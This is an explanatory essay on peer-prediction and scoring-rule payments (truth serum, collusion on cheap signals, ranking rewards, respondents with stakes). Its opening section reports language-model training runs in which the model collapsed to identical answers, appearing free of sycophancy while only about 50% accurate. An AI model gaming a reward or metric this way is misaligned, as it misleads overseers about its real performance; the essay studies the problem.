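Even a perfect version of this reward would only get the model to say what it believes. If the model is wrong, the reward preserves the error, as Mytsyk and colleagues note. The same limit probably applies to other uses of peer prediction on language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) has one model predict a second model's answer twice, once after seeing a third model's answer and once without it. The third model's answer can earn credit by making the second's easier to predict, but models trained on similar text may share mistakes that also help predict each other's answers.

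### When everyone gives the same answer

All these rules make honesty the best policy for people who expect others to be honest. In the restaurant example, suppose every diner says "liked it" regardless of the meal. Each gets 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99, compared with an average of about 0.90 when everyone is honest. A disappointed diner who tells the truth while everyone else says "liked it" gets 0.91. So always saying "liked it" is also an equilibrium, and it pays more than the honest one, even though the answers reveal nothing about the meal.

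The truth serum resists this better. If everyone chooses A and predicts that everyone will, both parts of the score are zero. With a weight of 1, an honest group's scores also total zero, so people lose nothing by colluding. With a weight of ½, the honest group in the 60/40 example would average 0.01 each, and the colluding group would still get zero. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates Prelec's result that, under the theorem's assumptions, the average answer score is higher when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium. One exception is yes-or-no questions, where a group scores just as well if everyone gives the opposite of their real answer.

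A language model's responses can gradually become identical without the model planning it. If all 64 responses are the same, they all get the same score, so training can't favor any of them. Two of the runs by Mytsyk and colleagues ended this way, with a model that gave the same answer whether or not the user had stated an opinion. By their main measure, this model was perfectly free of sycophancy, because the user's opinion never changed its answers. Its accuracy of about 50% revealed the problem, but only someone who had the correct answers could measure that.

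### Cheap signals that everyone can see

People can also coordinate without talking to each other. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade one another's essays. Counting an essay's spelling mistakes takes much less effort than reading it properly, and everyone who counts gets the same number.

Some peer-prediction rules try to prevent collusion by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. They pay two students for how often their grades for the same essay match, minus how often their grades for different essays match. In an invented example, half the essays are good, half have few spelling mistakes, and an essay's quality is unrelated to its spelling.

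| What the students do | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every essay good | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Read carefully | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Go by spelling | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The rule stops students from calling everything good, but it pays them more for counting mistakes than for reading. Gao and colleagues prove that, for any rule that uses only the students' reports and doesn't rely on knowing how those reports are related, there are situations in which honest grading isn't the best-paid equilibrium. If careful reading takes effort and checking a simpler signal, such as spelling, takes none, there are situations in which every student is better off when they all use the simpler signal. The organiser has only the reports, and can't tell from them whether the students agree about quality or about spelling.

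Gao and colleagues leave out Prelec's serum because it requires an unlimited number of respondents. But with a weight of 1, the serum pays every group zero in total, so students who all skip the reading lose nothing and save the effort. The theorems don't show how often people will do this. In some of the experiments Gao and colleagues review, participants mostly reported honestly, and in one they colluded.

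### Checking a few answers

One response is to have a teaching assistant regrade some of the essays and pay students for agreeing with the assistant on those. Gao and colleagues show that, for the unchecked essays, paying a flat amount is better than using peer prediction.

Suppose careful students in this example agree with the assistant 80% of the time, which earns them 0.3 under the same rule. Counting mistakes earns them 0 because the count is unrelated to the assistant's grade. Careful reading takes effort worth 0.03. If the assistant checks a share p of the essays and students earn a flat amount for the rest, reading carefully earns them 0.3 × p more than counting mistakes. Checking 10% of the essays is therefore enough to offset the effort.

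If peer prediction pays for the unchecked essays, careful students earn 0.3 − 0.03 = 0.27, whether or not the assistant checks. If all the students count mistakes instead, they earn 0.5 × (1 − p), where p is the share of essays the assistant checks. The assistant has to check 46% of the essays before this falls to 0.27. Peer prediction makes more checking necessary because it pays students for counting mistakes, which the checks are supposed to discourage.

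Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a flat payment never needs more checks than any of the general peer-prediction rules they examined. The flat payment also makes careful grading a student's best choice whatever the other students do. The proof doesn't count the cost of the payments, which is reasonable when they are course marks but less reasonable when they are money.

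Checking requires a trustworthy grader. Gao and colleagues think one is nearly always available at some cost, which seems right for essays. In harder cases, students will learn to match the teaching assistant's grades, including the mistakes.

### A payment rule for rankings

People who rate chatbot replies often rank them instead of grading each one. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple way to pay for these rankings. For every pair of items, two people each get a point if they put the pair in the same order and lose a point if they don't. If Alice ranks three replies 1, 2, 3 and Bob ranks them 1, 3, 2, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each gets 1 point, compared with 3 points each for identical rankings.

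This method pays people directly for agreeing, as did the payment that led the disappointed diner to lie. But Chen and colleagues assume that people have no reason to favour any item before they look at it, and that each person is more likely to see a pair in its true order than in reverse. Someone who thinks reply 2 is better than reply 3 should then expect others to think so too. The first assumption fails if raters know in advance that one reply came from a famous company's model and expect everyone else to favour it.

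Under these assumptions, an honest ranking has the highest expected score if the others are honest. It is also at least as likely as a dishonest ranking to reach any particular score. This matters for a student who only needs enough points to pass, or a worker who must reach a minimum score to be hired again.

Raters could still collude by ranking the replies in the order they appear. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest shuffling the replies separately for each rater and rewording them. If nobody can use the labels or the order, ranking honestly pays more than any other strategy except everybody reversing their ranking.

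However, shuffling the replies doesn't hide their length, so raters who all rank by length would still agree perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes each rater has only one set of impressions, with no easier alternative to careful reading. Rewording the replies to similar lengths would help, but the organiser has to think of each shortcut before blocking it. Occasional checks by a careful reader would work even against shortcuts nobody had thought of.

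### Respondents with a stake in the event

Most of the people in these examples care only about their payment, but some respondents also have a stake in the outcome. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers to pay her $100,000 if he doesn't recover by then, and she will pay at most $10,000 for this.

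An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she saw only a 10% chance of the payout, and so a 90% chance of recovery. In fact, she values money much more if her husband is well enough to enjoy it with her. Her decision fits many combinations of belief and value:

| Her belief that he will recover | Value of a dollar if he recovers, compared with a dollar if he doesn't |
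|---|---|
| 10% | 81 times as much |
| 50% | 9 times as much |
| 90% | The same |

More bets on his recovery can't distinguish between these. Two people from different rows would make the same choice every time, because a belief that he will recover and a preference for having money if he recovers affect every bet in the same way. A scoring rule is also a set of bets, so it has the same problem. The woman would report 90% if she were paid by the quadratic score.

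She has a stake in whether he recovers, and that changes what the payment is worth to her. She isn't trying to mislead anyone, and she gains nothing if others expect him to recover. In the earlier examples, a forecaster gained from reporting a higher number.

Tsakas's solution is to ask a wife about something she has no stake in once she knows how her husband is. Suppose he joins a trial that gives him a new drug or a placebo with equal probability. The researcher asks her how likely it is that he got the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't, and later pays her for the answer that applies. She no longer has a reason to distort that answer, because her husband's condition when she is paid is the same whether he got the drug or the placebo.

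Suppose she answers 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. These must average to the known 50%, so her overall chance of recovery in the trial, x, satisfies

0.25x + 0.5625(1 − x) = 0.5

which gives x = 0.2. Her belief that he would recover on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 10%. Since a placebo does nothing, this is also her belief without the trial.

If there is no trial, the researcher could tell her that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions mean nothing. Tsakas shows that a source of information like this nearly always exists. The method requires people to update their beliefs correctly, or the researcher to measure how they depart from correct updating. Somebody must also find out whether the husband recovered and what he took, so the method can't replace an answer key.

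### Respondents with a stake in the decision

Tsakas's method doesn't help if people want to influence a decision. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) examines how much a decision maker can guarantee when the experts' stakes have a known limit. In its example, a city will spend $30 million plus $100 million times the average probability that the experts give for a severe flood. Some experts have ties to construction firms, and others own land that would lose value.

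They prove that as long as the decision depends on what the experts believe, no payment rule with a limited budget can make it come out exactly as it would with honest experts. This remains true if the city changes how it turns forecasts into decisions. But the distortion has a limit. For a decision based on the average forecast, it is roughly proportional to

(total stakes / payment budget) × (slope of the decision)² / number of experts

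In the example, the slope is $100 million, the budget is $5 million and there are 20 experts. If each expert gains a tenth of a cent for every dollar the city spends, then under the payment rule that Wüthrich and colleagues propose, each will overstate the probability by 0.06, and the city will spend $6 million too much. Doubling the budget would halve the overspending.

Under the formula, consulting more experts reduces overspending if their total stakes stay the same, because each expert then has less influence. If the new experts have the same ties as the old ones, the total grows in proportion to the number of experts, and the city still overspends by $6 million.

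The payment rule is close to the best possible for decisions of this type. It pays most for accuracy where a forecast has the most effect on the decision. Suppose a single expert's forecast affects the decision only between 40% and 60%. Compared with an ordinary quadratic payment from the same budget, the penalty for a small lie is three times as large inside that range and half as large outside it.

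All-or-nothing decisions, like the mayor's choice between the park and the banquet hall, are worse, because no budget is large enough to rule out a tiny lie near the threshold. A gradual decision is safer, but some projects, such as a flood barrier, may be of little use if only half built.

Bribes are easier to prevent than personal stakes, because a briber has to make a profit. Suppose a construction firm offers experts a share of whatever the city spends. It must pay that share on the whole amount, including the $30 million the city would have spent anyway. With the city's $5 million budget, a firm that earns up to 10 cents per dollar of construction can't profit from a bribe. If the firm earns 20 cents, the city needs a budget of $10 million.

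### Payments that create a stake

Paying for honesty can also give people an incentive they didn't have before. In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) describe someone who answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a correct answer earns $1 and the forecast earns up to $2 under the quadratic score. A student who is 40% sure of the best answer can expect $1.92 from choosing it and reporting 40%, with $0.40 coming from the answer and $1.52 from the forecast. The student can get $2 for certain by picking an obviously wrong answer and reporting a 0% chance that it is correct.

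A payment that rises with the student's confidence avoids this, because the student then wants the best answer for both parts. The rule 2qo − q², which pays advisers for a good recommendation and an honest forecast, is one such payment. But Pęski and Stewart show that some questions have no safe payment. On a test with several problems, one can safely pay students to forecast their expected score, but not the probability that it will exceed some cutoff.

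### Stakes without an answer key

Tsakas, Wüthrich and colleagues, and Pęski and Stewart all rely on an outcome that somebody eventually observes. Without one, payments can still outweigh a small incentive to lie. Someone who must answer yes or no can't shade the answer slightly, as a forecaster can, so any lie is an outright one. In the restaurant example, the disappointed diner loses 0.04 points by lying. If the owner offers $10 for a good review, honesty pays more as long as the site pays over $250 per point and the diner expects the next reviewer to be honest.

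That condition is much less plausible if the owner makes the same offer to everybody. If all the diners say "liked it", each gets 0.99 points plus the owner's $10, more than they would get if they were all honest. The higher payment per point doesn't help, because it also increases the reward for agreeing on the false answer. The site can't tell from the reviews alone whether the diners were bribed or all liked the restaurant, so it would need to send a diner of its own.
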